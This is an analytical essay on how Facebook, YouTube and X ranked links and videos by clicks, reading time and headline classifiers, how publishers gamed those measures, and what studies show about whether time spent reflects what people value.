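Publishers kept writing clickbait. Rony, Hassan and Yousuf (2017), in *Diving Deep into Clickbaits*, collected 1.67 million links and videos that 153 American media organisations posted to Facebook from 2014 to 2016. They trained software to identify clickbait, using 32,000 headlines that volunteers had labelled as clickbait or not. It classed 34% of the mainstream outlets' headlines as clickbait, and 39% of those from outlets known for conspiracy theories, satire, junk science or clickbait.

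These percentages probably overstate the amount of deception, because the classifier used only the style of a headline. It found the highest rates of clickbait among entertainment and lifestyle broadcasters, at 62%, and satirical sites, at 53%, compared with 46% for sites that other sources had already listed as clickbait publishers. Rony and colleagues pooled all three years, so their totals can't show whether clickbait became less common after August 2014.

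*The reach of commercially motivated junk news on Facebook* (Burger, Kanhai and colleagues, 2019) compared Dutch pages that published low-quality, shareable clickbait with mainstream Dutch news between 2013 and 2017. The junk pages drew more interactions in total than mainstream news, and their interactions grew faster. From the start of 2016, the average junk post also drew more interactions than the average mainstream post.

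The Netherlands is a useful case because Facebook did not extend its later headline classifier to Dutch until July 2018. El-Arini and Tang did not restrict the 2014 filter to any language, so for nearly four years the behavioural signals were probably the only ones applied to Dutch clickbait, which thrived during that time. Dutch clickbait pages might have grown even faster without the filter. They also drew plenty of likes and shares, which the filter's second signal treated as evidence of value. Still, the Dutch figures make it hard to believe that Facebook had solved the problem by penalising links from which readers quickly returned.

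### From penalising short visits to rewarding long ones

In June 2015, Facebook also began counting how long people looked at a post in the feed, whether or not they clicked. Yu and Tas explained in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* that people often care about a post without reacting to it. For example, someone may want to read about a serious current event but not "like" it. Reactions were also a weak signal in the 2014 filter, since serious news can draw many clicks and few reactions.

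Facebook looked for posts that a person spent significantly longer on than most others they saw. Yu and Tas did not want to use the raw number of seconds, since a person may spend ten seconds on a post because they enjoy it or because their connection is slow. Under the comparison, ten seconds means more from someone who usually scrolls on after three than from someone who spends ten on everything. This corrects for differences between people but, as Yu and Tas described it, not for differences between posts, so a long, dull post could still outscore a short, delightful one.

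In April 2016 Facebook began to predict how long each user would spend on an article after clicking. Blank and Xu wrote in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* that the prediction would cover articles opened in Facebook's mobile browser and Instant Articles, a format that loads inside Facebook's app. Facebook counted time only after the page had fully loaded, and only "within a threshold" to avoid favouring long articles.

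Blank and Xu gave no formula. A simple rule that fits their description is

score = P(click) × average of min(t, c)

where P(click) is the chance that the user clicks, t is the reading time in seconds after the page loads, and c is the threshold. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of clicking on each of two articles and would spend 50 seconds on one and 300 on the other. Without a threshold they score 2.5 and 15, so the long article wins by a factor of six. With a threshold of 60 seconds they score 2.5 and 3.

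Reading time in Facebook's own browser is a cleaner measure than the time away from Facebook that the company used in 2014. But it may not be more informative, because in Kim and colleagues' search data, time on the clicked page was a worse guide to satisfaction than time away from the search results.

Blank and Xu described the 2014 filter as taking into account the times when someone "came straight back to News Feed", and Facebook likewise said in an August 2016 post that the update reduced the reach of posts with quick returns. Both describe a penalty for short visits, and the April 2016 change added a reward for long ones. The table compares two invented rules, a penalty for visits under ten seconds and a reward that grows with the length of the visit up to 60 seconds.

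| Reading time | Credit under the penalty | Credit under the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 | 0.08 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 0.33 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 180 seconds | 1 | 1 |

Under the reward, a publisher whose readers stay for 20 seconds can triple its credit by keeping them for a minute, even if they get nothing from the extra 40 seconds. The threshold limits this incentive, but Facebook didn't say what the threshold was.

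### Judging headlines and pages directly

Signals based on reading time have two weaknesses that no threshold can fix. Facebook can't measure visits to a new link until it has shown the link to people and let some of them waste a click. A misleading headline can also pass if the page holds people's attention. The classifier that Facebook introduced in August 2016 can classify a headline before anyone clicks on it.

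Facebook's staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether each one left out information that readers needed to understand the article, or exaggerated misleadingly. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet" leaves out the person's name. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" is misleading because apples are bad only for people who eat too many. A team reviewed thousands of the headlines and checked one another's decisions. Facebook then built a system to find phrases that were common in the clickbait and absent from other headlines, and compared the system to an email spam filter.

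Facebook did not publish its method, but a spam filter of this kind typically compares how often a phrase appears in clickbait and in other headlines. In an invented example, 10% of headlines are clickbait, and "you'll never believe" appears in 2% of those and 0.02% of the rest. Out of 100,000 headlines, 200 clickbait headlines and 18 others will contain the phrase, so a headline with the phrase has about a 92% chance of being clickbait. A publisher can get around such a filter by writing clickbait without the phrase.

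Facebook used the classifier to find Pages and websites that consistently posted clickbait, then ranked all their links lower until they stopped. Mosseri hoped this would give publishers a reason to change. He declined to tell USA Today how many clickbait headlines would trigger the penalty, to make it harder to game. He said it was "really aimed at the worst offenders", according to Business Insider's *Facebook is changing its News Feed to try to stomp out 'clickbait'*.

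Penalizing a whole source is crude, because if a fifth of a Page's posts are clickbait, Facebook must either let them through or demote the other four fifths too. In May 2017 it began to judge individual posts as well as their sources, as Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) explained in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*. It also used hundreds of thousands of labelled headlines to split the classifier into two signals, one for withholding information and one for exaggeration. Babu and colleagues said that separate signals worked better but gave no error rates. One of their examples shows why separate signals would help. The headline, which promises that ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth, withholds nothing, and its wording has little in common with "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS".

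Even an accurate headline can lead to a bad page. *Reducing Links to Low-Quality Web Page Experiences* (Lin and Guo, 2017) described a system for finding pages with little substance and many disruptive, shocking or malicious advertisements. Facebook reviewed hundreds of thousands of web pages, trained software to recognise the low-quality ones, and ranked links to those pages lower. It also barred some of those links from its paid advertising. Facebook might have missed such pages if it had measured only reading time, since a reader may stay a long time just to get past the advertisements.

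Facebook made two smaller changes that summer. In June it began to demote links shared mainly by people who make vast numbers of public posts every day, as it explained in *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed* (2017). The 2016 classifier had covered links to text articles but not videos, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook moves to crack down on 'clickbait' in news feeds* (2016). In August Facebook began to demote still images with fake play buttons, which spammers were using to draw clicks, according to its post *Taking Action Against Video Clickbait* (2017).

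### Did the classifiers work better than reading time?

In the 2020 version of their paper, Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the case as a progression. Recommenders first rewarded clicks, then used measures that are "harder to game", such as dwell time, and finally used classifiers trained on human labels. They write that recommenders with such classifiers are "more effective" than those with only hand-designed measures, and attribute this to more human feedback and more flexible models.

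They give no figures for this comparison and cite no study that made it. For Facebook, they cite the August 2016 announcement, which appeared before the classifier had any results to report. They also offer no test of their claim that dwell time is harder to game than clicks. The claim is plausible, because a publisher can raise clicks by rewriting one line but has to change the page itself to keep readers on it.

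Their account also makes the shift to classifiers look neater than it was. They say most large systems train classifiers "instead" of relying on hand-designed measures. But Facebook had expanded its use of reading time only four months before it introduced the classifier, and its announcement didn't say it would stop using the older signals.

I doubt the quantity of feedback explains much.

Facebook records far more clicks than its staff could ever label headlines, so the labels' advantage is more likely to be relevance than quantity. Reviewers judged whether a headline withheld information or exaggerated, which is what Facebook wanted to reduce, whereas a quick return could also mean that the article was short.

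The best public evidence for the classifiers comes from BuzzSumo, a company that tracks how often people share articles. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* summarises its reports. Before the 2017 update, people shared the most popular headlines that withheld information millions of times on Facebook. Afterwards, only two such posts passed 200,000 shares. The drop is much sharper than any on record for the 2014 filter, and its timing fits the update. But BuzzSumo also found that sharing declined generally over the same period, and its analysis had no comparison group.

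BuzzSumo found that people shared more partisan and "tribal" material, the one exception to the decline. The 2019 paper calls one form of this material partisan emotional clickbait and gives the example "Democrats are freaking out over a possible President Trump". Such a headline doesn't obviously withhold information, so a classifier that detects withholding would probably not flag it. The switch to this material may have done little damage, since readers in the paper's experiments who got an emotional partisan headline were no more polarised or distrustful of online news than those who got a plain one above the same article. But those experiments tested a single exposure, and the rise in partisan sharing may have had causes other than Facebook's rules.

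If a classifier caught fewer headlines over time, that would not be enough to show that it worked, since publishers may have learned to avoid the phrases it detects. A fair test would need new human judgments of the headlines people see, or ratings from the people who clicked on them. In 2017, Mosseri predicted to BuzzFeed News that the updates on clickbait headlines and ad-filled pages would improve the quality of links more than Facebook's other recent measures.

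### Meta's current rules

Meta still appears to demote clickbait, although it has dropped several of the measures it once used alongside the headline classifier. The company included clickbait in the list of demoted content it published in September 2021, according to Reuters' *Facebook explains content it demotes in news feed in bid for transparency* (2021). The log of changes to that list in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* lists no removal of the rule on clickbait links up to July 2025.

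The log does record the end of many other rules. In September 2022 Meta stopped demoting links to "low quality browsing experiences". In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines at once, including those on ad farms, on websites with little original content and on inauthentic sharing. These seem to cover most of what Facebook added in 2017 and 2018 against low-quality pages and compulsive sharers. Another covered "Click-Gap", a check on websites that get far more of their traffic from Facebook than their standing on the wider web would suggest. For most of the fourteen, Meta did not say whether it had stopped the demotions or only withdrawn the published rule.

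The log is also imperfect. In an October 2024 entry, Meta admitted that it had stopped using a demotion for fake accounts in 2022 and had failed to log the change. The lack of an entry about clickbait is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that the rule is still in use.

Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says that the strength of a demotion can depend on how often the poster has broken the rules before and on the confidence level of the software's prediction. Neither document mentions reading time or quick returns to Facebook, so publishers can't tell from them whether quick returns still count against a link.

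## How can a page hold visitors longer without serving them better?

A publisher who suspects that a platform ranks links by reading time can lengthen visits in several ways that don't help the reader. Platforms can defeat many of these tactics by measuring time more carefully. Padding is harder to defeat because it often takes less effort than improving the page.

### Tactics and countermeasures

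| Tactic | What it inflates | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the promised answer | Reading or viewing time | Ratings from readers |
| Padding | Reading or viewing time | A cap on the time that counts, or comparison with pages of similar length |
| Splitting a page | Page views, and sometimes time | Timing the visit as a whole |
| Slow loading | Time until the visitor returns | Starting the clock once the page has loaded |
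| Autoplaying video | Video views and viewing time | A longer minimum, or counting only videos that people start themselves |
| Obstructing the back button | Time until the visitor returns | A ban, with lower ranking as the penalty |
| Automated visits | Any of these | Counting only visits from established accounts |

A site can insert pages into the browser's history, so that someone who presses "back" lands on advertisements or recommended articles instead of the search results. A platform that times visits by when people return would record a longer stay, even if the visitor tried to leave at once. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) banned the practice in April and said that from 15 June such sites could lose their place in search results. Google said the practice was rising but gave no figures. It warned that the code sometimes comes from a site's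 advertising supplier, so some owners may not know their sites do this. Google objected that the practice frustrates visitors and didn't mention dwell time, so the sites may simply have wanted to show more advertisements.

Slow loading also inflates this measurement. If a page takes eight seconds to load and the reader leaves disappointed four seconds later, the visit lasts twelve seconds and passes a ten-second cutoff. In 2016 Facebook began counting time only after the page had loaded. Few publishers would slow a page down on purpose, since some visitors give up waiting, so the pages that benefited from the older measurement were more likely slow for other reasons, such as heavy advertising.

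Yahoo's users spent less time on slideshows than on articles, which doesn't support the common claim that publishers use slideshows to hold visitors longer. But Yahoo was comparing different material, so its figures don't show what happens when a publisher splits a given article into slides. A slideshow that loads a new page for each picture multiplies page views, which may be the real reason sites that sell advertising by the view use them.

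The effect of splitting an article into slides depends on which of the time measurements compared by Kim and colleagues is used. If a reader spends six seconds on each of ten slides, the time on the clicked page is six seconds, but the time on that page and the pages reached through its links is a minute. Yahoo's correction for different formats could even encourage splitting. Suppose a typical visit lasts 30 seconds for slideshows and 50 for articles, with the same spread on the log scale. A 40-second visit to a slideshow then counts as 67 seconds on an article, so a publisher whose article holds people for 40 seconds would gain by turning it into a slideshow that holds them just as long.

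Videos that play automatically can gain views from people who never chose to watch. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* notes that Facebook counted a view after three seconds, so someone scrolling past slowly could count as a viewer. Facebook also let advertisers pay only for viewers who stayed for ten seconds. A longer minimum makes accidental views rarer, but it gives video makers a reason to stall until the minimum has passed. Ryan Broderick, a journalist quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2022), described Facebook's video section as dominated by magicians and stage performers whose surreal videos distracted people for long enough to trigger an advertisement. This is a critic's description, not a measurement, but it fits the tactic of delaying the answer.

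Automated visits are the crudest method, since a program can keep a page open as long as its owner likes. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives a related example of a restaurant that pays people to check in at its address so that it looks popular on a review site. A platform can ignore new accounts, but then it learns nothing about its newest users. WeChat instead relaxed its rule for light users, and a new automated account could exploit the relaxed rule.

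### An hour of editing or an hour of padding

Padding makes readers spend more time on a page, so it works without any technical trick. Suppose a publisher has one hour to work on a page that holds readers for 20 seconds. Using the hour to edit would add 10 seconds and give readers one more unit of value, while using it to pad would add 25 seconds and remove half a unit. The table shows the page's score under four rules, including the curve that WeChat used to weight reading time.

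| Scoring rule | Page as it is | After an hour of editing | After an hour of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second counts | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| WeChat's curve | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Seconds count up to 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Full credit after 10 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A publisher ranked by every second or by WeChat's curve will pad the page. With a cap at 30 seconds, both padding and editing can gain the last 10 seconds, but padding takes 24 minutes and editing takes an hour. The cap still limits the damage, because readers lose 0.2 units from 24 minutes of padding instead of 0.5 from a full hour. Under the last rule, the publisher gains nothing from either method because the page already passes the cutoff. If the page held people for only five seconds, the publisher could reach the cutoff with 12 minutes of padding or 30 minutes of editing.

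Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. In their model, someone divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and an evaluator who can't see the effort scores only its measurable results. They ask whether the person could replace an hour of the effort the evaluator wants with less than an hour of other effort and still get results at least as good. Here the answer is yes, because padding replaces an hour of editing in

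10 / 25 = 0.4 hours

The publisher can then spend the 36 minutes saved on more padding and score even higher. So editing can't be the best choice under any rule that always gives more credit for more time, however little each extra minute earns. A cap is an exception only because time beyond it earns no credit.

### Weaker incentives or a second measure

Economists had studied the same problem in pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers who divide their attention among tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a factory pays by the piece and can't check quality, workers may produce more pieces of worse quality. Opponents of paying teachers by test scores similarly argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract in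 such cases, even when one part of the job is easy to measure. They mention that a publication might pay a freelancer by the word but give its staff reporters a fixed wage.

Giving no credit for time is a news feed's equivalent of a fixed wage. Whether it helps depends on the publisher's other motives. A publisher that wants to please readers for its own reasons, such as winning subscribers, might then spend the whole hour editing and add one unit of value. With the 30-second cap, the same publisher might pad for 24 minutes and edit for 36, which adds 0.4 units overall. But a publisher with no such motive would neither pad nor edit if time earned no credit. Removing time from the score would also bring back the clickbait that Facebook added it to catch.

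Another solution, from Kleinberg and Raghavan, is to reward two measures that good work improves together. In their classroom example, cheating on a test and copying homework each raise one mark faster than studying does, but studying raises both. A teacher who weights the two marks correctly can make studying the best use of a student's time.

The same can work for the page. Suppose an hour of editing also brings two extra shares per hundred readers, and an hour spent pestering readers to share brings three. To match an hour of editing on both measures, the publisher would need 0.4 hours of padding and 0.67 hours of pestering. Together these take more than an hour, so some weighting of the two measures must make editing the best use of the publisher's time.

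| Value of one share | Hour of editing | Hour of padding | Hour of pestering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 8 seconds | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| 12 seconds | 34 | 25 | 36 |

Editing is the best option only if a share is worth between 7.5 and 10 seconds. Facebook's 2014 filter also combined time with reactions, so it may have had some protection of this kind, but a platform would have to know a lot about publishers' work to find such a narrow range. The range would be wider if padding annoyed readers and made them share less, an effect that Kleinberg and Raghavan's model doesn't include.

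If a language model lets the publisher pad ten times as fast but edit no faster, the publisher can match an hour of editing with 0.04 hours of padding and 0.67 hours of pestering, or about 43 minutes in all. No weighting of the two measures would then make editing worthwhile. A model that also made editing ten times faster would restore the incentive to edit. But padding seems easier to automate, because nobody has to check that it is useful.

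Evaluating the same site repeatedly could help. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* describes Harris and colleagues' version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which real improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming does not. This lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. A news site partly fits this model, because a better reporter also improves next month's articles, while the site has to pad each new article separately.

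Facebook also relied on keeping its rules secret, which is a weaker defence. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that people learn such rules by watching the decisions they produce, and that secrecy favours insiders until then.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) find in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that making a measure harder to game can lower the average quality of what people consume. In their model, creators compete for recommendations by putting effort into quality, which users like, and into gaming tricks, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users refuse anything that leaves them worse off than going elsewhere, so a creator who adds tricks must add enough quality to keep them. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and when tricks take more effort, creators may cut back on both.

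That doesn't mean users are worse off, because "quality" in the model is the creator's effort and not the user's overall benefit. In one version of the model, a user's benefit is

quality − tricks / t + baseline

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks. Take a user with a tolerance of 1 and a baseline of 1. A creator who uses 1.5 units of tricks needs only half a unit of quality to keep that user, whose benefit is then zero. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to invest in either, and the user would get the baseline benefit of 1. Ranking by engagement can thus leave people worse off than random recommendations.

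The model assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, which fits clickbait badly. The evidence that quality and tricks go together is also thin. Immorlica and colleagues used survey responses from 1,730 Twitter users, with an angry tone as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. In feeds ranked by engagement, the correlation between the two was 0.13. Likes are themselves engagement, so this could just mean that angry tweets attract likes.

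### YouTube's switch to watch time

YouTube is the most complete example of a large platform that ranked by time. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, the software recommended whatever would get the most clicks. Goodrow told Business Insider that this made people hop from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The software counted that click as a success, as well as the clicks the viewer made while continuing to look.

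On 15 March 2012, YouTube began basing its recommendations on watch time instead of views. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow said that just as many people kept visiting and that watch time rose. Some creators phoned to complain about lost income, including one who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow called misleading. This is decent evidence that the change hurt the kind of deceptive videos it targeted.

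Ribes (2020) writes in *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?* that the change also removed the "Reply Girls". These creators used sexualised preview pictures and posted several short videos a day as replies to popular videos, because replies appeared beside the originals. Viewers disliked the replies and often left early, but their clicks and angry comments counted in the replies' favour.

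In August 2012, YouTube reasoned that more viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they had found. This is close to the inference that El-Arini and Tang made about time away from Facebook. YouTube also said that longer viewing created more chances to earn revenue. It credited each video with the time people spent watching it and the viewing that followed. Under such a rule, a one-minute video that leads to fourteen more minutes of viewing would beat a ten-minute video after which people leave. In October, YouTube extended its use of watch time to search results, after trials that produced "less clicking, more watching".

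Reports of the early results conflict. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reported that average watch time reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* put the average at 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January. If both reports are right, most of the increase came before the March change. Softpedia also reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, whereas YouTube said that total viewing time rose immediately. None of these figures shows whether people were more satisfied.

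### Did ranking by time make videos longer?

Within months, creators began to experiment with the length of their videos. In its August 2012 post, YouTube said that some had shortened their videos, hoping more viewers would finish them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both and pointed out that viewers may leave a comedy sketch that drags on.

Many creators did make longer videos in the years that followed. Ribes studied 3,376 videos from 25 animation channels and found that the average length rose from 45 seconds in 2010 to 3 minutes in 2012 and almost 10 minutes in 2018. Animation is slow work, so the animators saved effort by drawing simpler characters and leaving out backgrounds. They also posted tutorials, product reviews and question-and-answer videos with little or no animation. Ribes argues that the new ranking pushed aside short, laborious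 work. This shift looks much like the hour of padding, though viewers may have liked some of the new formats.

Ribes had no comparison group and chose the channels from a 2019 ranking, which favours those that had adapted successfully. The early averages are also based on little data, since only three of the channels posted in 2011, with 28 videos between them.

Advertising gave creators another reason to lengthen their videos. YouTube allowed one ad break in videos shorter than ten minutes and any number in longer ones. Few creators seem to have known this until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option obvious. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, studied about 1.35 million videos by German creators whose videos had mostly been shorter than ten minutes. After the tool appeared, but not before, an unusual number of videos ran just over ten minutes, especially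 among creators whose videos had already been close to that length. The share of videos lasting 10 to 14 minutes grew among creators who carried advertising but not among those who didn't.

This is the strongest evidence on video length, because both groups faced the same ranking system and only one could profit from extra ad breaks. It shows that the advertising rule lengthened videos, but ranking by time may also have had an effect, since YouTube used watch time throughout the period Kerkhof studied.

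Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* describes a creator named Ko, who went from making videos of 6 or 7 minutes to videos of 12 to 16 because Ko thought that the ranking favoured long videos and that they had room for several advertisements. Tubefilter's *Cracking YouTube In 2017* (2017) reported that videos of 7 to 16 minutes performed up to 50% better than shorter or longer ones. This is only a correlation, and it suggests that extra length stopped helping after a point.

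YouTube made longer videos possible by loosening its upload limits. It had capped most uploads at ten minutes in March 2006, and *Understanding the Characteristics of Internet Short Video Sharing* (2007) found that people split long videos into parts to get around the cap. By 2014, according to *Trending Videos* (2014), the standard limit was 15.5 minutes, and accounts in good standing could upload videos of up to 12 hours.

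YouTube's explanation is that viewers want long videos. OutlierKit, which sells tools to creators, quotes YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying that the company does not set out to promote them. ETCentric's *YouTube Connected TV Popularity Prompts Ad Break Testing* reports a YouTube figure that 65% of American viewing time on television sets goes to videos of at least 21 minutes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because long videos count for more when viewing is measured by time. Someone who watches four 4-minute videos and one 30-minute video spends 65% of the time on the long one.

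The evidence suggests that ranking by time contributed to longer videos, but nobody seems to have separated its effect from those of advertising, upload limits and demand. Edwin Chen, who worked on the problem at YouTube, is more certain, writing in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* that optimising for watch time led to "longer videos for the sake of longer videos" and to clicks on racy preview pictures. Chen now runs a company that sells human ratings as an alternative. But the remark about pictures is awkward for YouTube, which in 2012 had mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as a fault of ranking by views.

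It is also unclear whether viewers lost out. Kerkhof found that videos with more advertising breaks got more views but relatively fewer likes. Creators who gained the option of extra breaks became about 20 percentage points less likely to cover the most popular subjects, so viewers with unusual tastes may have benefited. Critics inside and outside YouTube told Fortune (2019) that its focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, while a spokeswoman said YouTube had adopted watch time to reduce clickbait. Both could be true, since a viewer may watch an offensive video to the end. By then YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.

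## Do people value what they spend their time on?

Even if a platform timed every visit perfectly and no publisher padded a page, time would be an unreliable measure of value, because people sometimes stay longer than they want to. Studies that compare what people do online with what they say they want usually find a gap, but its size depends on the behaviour, and almost none of the studies isolates time after a click.

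### Two selves and one session

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl even though the guest would rather have it out of reach. They assume that the platform aims only to benefit its users, so any harm in their model comes from misreading users' behaviour.

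In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves share control over when to stop. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If that item makes it want another, the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

Four quantities determine what happens. The average value of an item is v, and W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self wants more with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). This gives

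average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The net benefit is the gain from the items the user wanted minus the loss from the time spent on the rest, which bring the reflective self nothing. The reflective self foresees both, so the user stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

The table applies these formulas to four invented sets of videos, with W equal to 1.

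| Videos on offer | v | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 1.8 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 videos | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.8 | 6/7 | 1/2 | 8 videos | 4.6 |
| Harder to stop watching | 1.8 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 8 videos | 1 |
| One video settles the question | 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 videos | 4 |

Better content can lengthen a session, as in the second row, or shorten it, as in the last. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know how to pair earphones with a phone. One clear video would serve that person best, but a string of poor ones would keep them watching longer. In the two middle rows, sessions grow from six videos to eight, but the benefit rises in one and falls by two thirds in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

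If the platform in the third row kept making its videos harder to stop watching, sessions would reach nine videos when p is 0.8. The user's net benefit would then be zero, and any further increase in p would make the user quit altogether. The platform would see sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is all that changes, the setting that maximises time leaves the user with no net benefit.

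In their analysis, choosing the content that holds people longest comes close to choosing what is best for them if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the two choices differ, the content that maximises time must either be more moreish or keep people interested for longer at a lower value per item.

The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to data. It also counts items in a session, whereas Facebook's 2014 filter used the time after a single click. The same reasoning probably applies to a long article, since the reader repeatedly decides whether to go on, but the impulsive self has less chance to take over on a short page.

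### Regret and the length of a session

If the model is right, people should regret the total length of a session less than the part they didn't want. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in a week-long study of 21 people, mostly undergraduates. When participants closed a social media app, they answered questions on their phones about how much they regretted the session and whether they had spent more or less time than they intended.

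Across 1,445 sessions, regret correlated at 0.20 with session length and at 0.48 with the gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they spent. Length alone therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in regret, and the gap alone for about 23%. When Ahmed and colleagues put both into one statistical model, the estimated effect of length halved and the effect of the gap barely changed. They also cite an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions in which length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt.

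The gap may look more important than it is, because people reported it at the same time as their regret. Someone annoyed at having opened Instagram may be more likely to say they meant to spend less time there.

Regret was also higher between midnight and 10 a.m., even after Ahmed and colleagues accounted for sessions being longer at night. This fits the model, in which people give up more by staying when the alternative, such as sleep, is worth more. They also report more regret after people switched from a work app, but that result is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

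For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues captured the phone screens of 17 people every five seconds for a week and used a language model to sort 34,313 of the images by activity. Each evening, participants reviewed their screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted. They regretted unintended use most and, within social media, were most likely to regret viewing recommended posts and comments. People who opened an app to message someone ended up doing something else there over 60% of the time, though they regretted those sessions only slightly more than others.

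Length of use did help predict regret in this study, so time carries some information. But both studies timed app use, and neither shows how people felt about the time they spent on a page after clicking a link.

### Comparing engagement with stated preferences

Larger studies have compared engagement with stated preferences, or what people say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant went through both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Differences between people therefore can't explain the results.

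Participants rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets slightly lower than the chronological set's, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues compare these results with Twitter's own experiments, in which the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. Twitter seems to have gained that extra time with a feed that people barely preferred and whose political content they liked less.

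Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten actions, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli and colleagues tested the ranking as a whole, so their results don't show whether lingering was a better or worse guide than the other signals.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined some of the signals separately. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 personal values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They measured how well the two sets of values matched on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, averaging 0.30. Among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote ones that expressed other values,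 with an average of −0.15.

| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. People often reply to argue, and X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65 replies. A second study again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

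X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave the explanation some support. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that predicted replies had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait". Bier added that X had since cut it by an order of magnitude by giving predicted replies far more weight when the post came from a friend.

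Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says the study found that people engage more with content they disagree with. This claim is too broad, because likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the engagement, matched people's values. The article also lists reading time among the signals X uses, but Epstein and colleagues did not measure it.

### What people choose and what leaves them better off

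*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied young American adults who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

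This is weak evidence about how common the gap is. The researchers wanted to interview people about the gap, so they excluded the four who didn't show it and analyzed 20 who did. They counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a low-quality type of post after giving that type one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a person with no strong preference could easily meet that test.

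The interviews are more informative. Participants built a news feed for an imagined user from a set of 15 posts, and most preferred the result to a feed ranked by engagement. Their feeds had less in common with the engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds did. But they were deciding what someone else should see, and people may apply higher standards to that than to what they choose for themselves.

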